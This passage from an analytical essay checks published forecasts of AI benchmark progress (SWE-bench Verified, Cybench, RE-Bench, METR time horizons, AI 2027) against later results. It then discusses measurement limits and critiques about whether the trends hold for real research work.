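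For their real forecasts, they used release date to predict a model's Elo rating and then used that rating to predict its score, because nearly all leading AI models had Elo ratings. They made one forecast for a simple scaffold and one for the best published scaffolds.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffold | Threshold | Forecast date for the threshold (95% interval) |
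|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.73 | not forecast | 1, the expert level | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks are for the best scaffolds. All three intervals extend much further after the forecast date than before it, as expected from Fieller's method.

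On SWE-bench Verified, the best score in OpenAI's audit of February 2026 was 80.9%. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high, which is less than the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points. But this is a lenient test of the forecast, because the best public scaffold had already reached 62% when the forecast came out and the score could not go above 100%. The S-curve also assumed that a perfect score was possible, although the benchmark has faulty tests.

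A more aggressive forecast for the same benchmark was less accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, put the actual score at about 75%.

### Scoring METR's trend

METR's original trend, by contrast, predicted too little progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached 3.2 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a level the trend would not have reached until March 2027.

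The same paper contained faster trends, including a doubling time of 143 days for AI models from 2024 alone. The table compares both with the five-model line and adds GPT-6 Astra, a later AI model that OpenAI released in early September 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, taken here as 40 hours.

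| Forecast | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 207-day doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 143-day doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 hours | 15 hours |
| Five-model line | 7.1 hours (2.8 to 18) | 19 hours (6.6 to 52) |
| METR's result | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

All three forecasts are too low both times. The five-model line is the closest, but it was fitted to nine more months of data. Both results fall inside its prediction interval, but the interval is wide enough to include much slower progress too.

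Some of the miss comes from changes in measurement. METR changed its task suite between the forecast and the result, and Costa found that one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one. Adjusting the 207-day forecast for this raises it from 3.2 to 4.0 hours. METR also changed its fitting method, and its lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, which is still above 4.0 hours but almost exactly what the 143-day trend predicted. The easy stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the miss, because all of this growth happened above 30 minutes.

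We can therefore be fairly confident that the horizon grew faster than the long-run trend, but not about how much faster. METR had tested that trend backwards by checking whether results from 2023 to 2025 AI models, excluding the shortest tasks, implied a similar pace since 2019. They did, though the recent pace was about 20% faster. The test could not show whether the pace would continue.

Forecasts that built in acceleration have a mixed record. According to another commenter in tdo's thread, an accelerating curve from *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes that August, and the commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early at that point. But Naam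 notes that the scenario had AI models completing tasks that take several months by November 2026, far longer than the work week reported for Astra.

Mythos Preview also provides a test of forecasting one measure from another. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted METR's time horizons to Anthropic's capability scores and predicted that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of 5.5 hours at 80% success. That is about half a doubling above Naam's figure of 4 hours, a good result for an AI model beyond the range of the data. The prediction for 50% success was 40 hours, from a fit with an R-squared above 0.99, but METR's suite at the time could not test that prediction.

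### Running out of hard tasks

Estimating a 50% horizon requires both tasks that the AI model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the data show that its horizon is long but put only a weak upper limit on it. The measured horizon keeps rising, and its uncertainty interval widens.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was then about 14.5 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20. Very few tasks in the suite took people more than 16 hours, which is why METR warned about horizons above that level. The five-model line passed that level in August 2026. From then on, it would have been hard to tell a result exactly on trend from one far above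 it on that suite.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it. Measuring horizons at higher success rates is even harder. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect AI model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

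METR published a larger task suite with the update by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Faisal gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and that pace continues, it will reach 167 hours around April 2027, before the earliest date in the five-model interval.

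This is a new measurement of the trend rather than a clean test of the old forecasts. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and errors in them could bias the newest horizons. A second change of suite could also stretch the scale again. Testing the same AI models on both suites would show how much the scale stretches, but only for models weak enough for the old suite to measure.

The results were different on the open-ended tasks. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time-horizon forecast that is right about the tasks METR can score automatically can therefore be wrong about research that depends on judgement.

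### Does the trend hold for real work?

Critics had questioned the tasks long before that update. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI systems, and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR had acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and real ones, but the dispute stayed fairly abstract until AI companies released data on their own work.

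Naam used those data in November 2026 to argue that the forecasts are badly wrong about AI research itself. OpenAI and Google have published success rates on internal tasks of different lengths. By Naam's reading, AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting scores on the capabilities index into 80% horizons gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. This gap is larger than expected, though some gap was likely because specialists were already known to finish METR's tasks in as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer takes.

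A constant gap would only delay a forecast, in this case by about 18 months (five doublings of 3.6 months each). Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If that continues, the two measures will need trend lines with different slopes, and adding a fixed delay to a forecast for one won't give a correct forecast for the other.

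The size of the gap is sensitive to faulty tasks. An AI model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success and METR's typical success curve has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If 10% of the tasks at every length are too vague to solve, the model has to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon drops to about 5 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for vague requests and broken tools, and reports that other reasonable adjustments don't change the overall conclusions much. Faulty tasks are a poor explanation for slow growth, because if their share stays the same, the measured horizon is too short by a constant factor but still doubles at the true rate.

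A stronger objection is that the mix of tasks changes. METR gives every AI model the same tasks, whereas researchers at a company choose what to delegate. As models improve, researchers delegate vaguer and harder 16-minute tasks that they would previously have done themselves, so the success rate at that length can stay flat. The company data would be much more informative about growth if they included a fixed set of tasks given to each successive model.

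Four months is also a short period, in which horizons should double only about 1.1 times at METR's latest pace. METR describes errors of a factor of two in either direction as normal for its own horizon estimates. Google's data cover only one period, so they are evidence that the gap exists but not that it grows.

In an earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as changing circumstances or limited resources. AI models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, as Naam would expect. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, and METR found no plateau on the messier half. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so they were tidier than most work at an AI company. METR also accepts that training on automatically scored tasks makes it hard to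 build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance.
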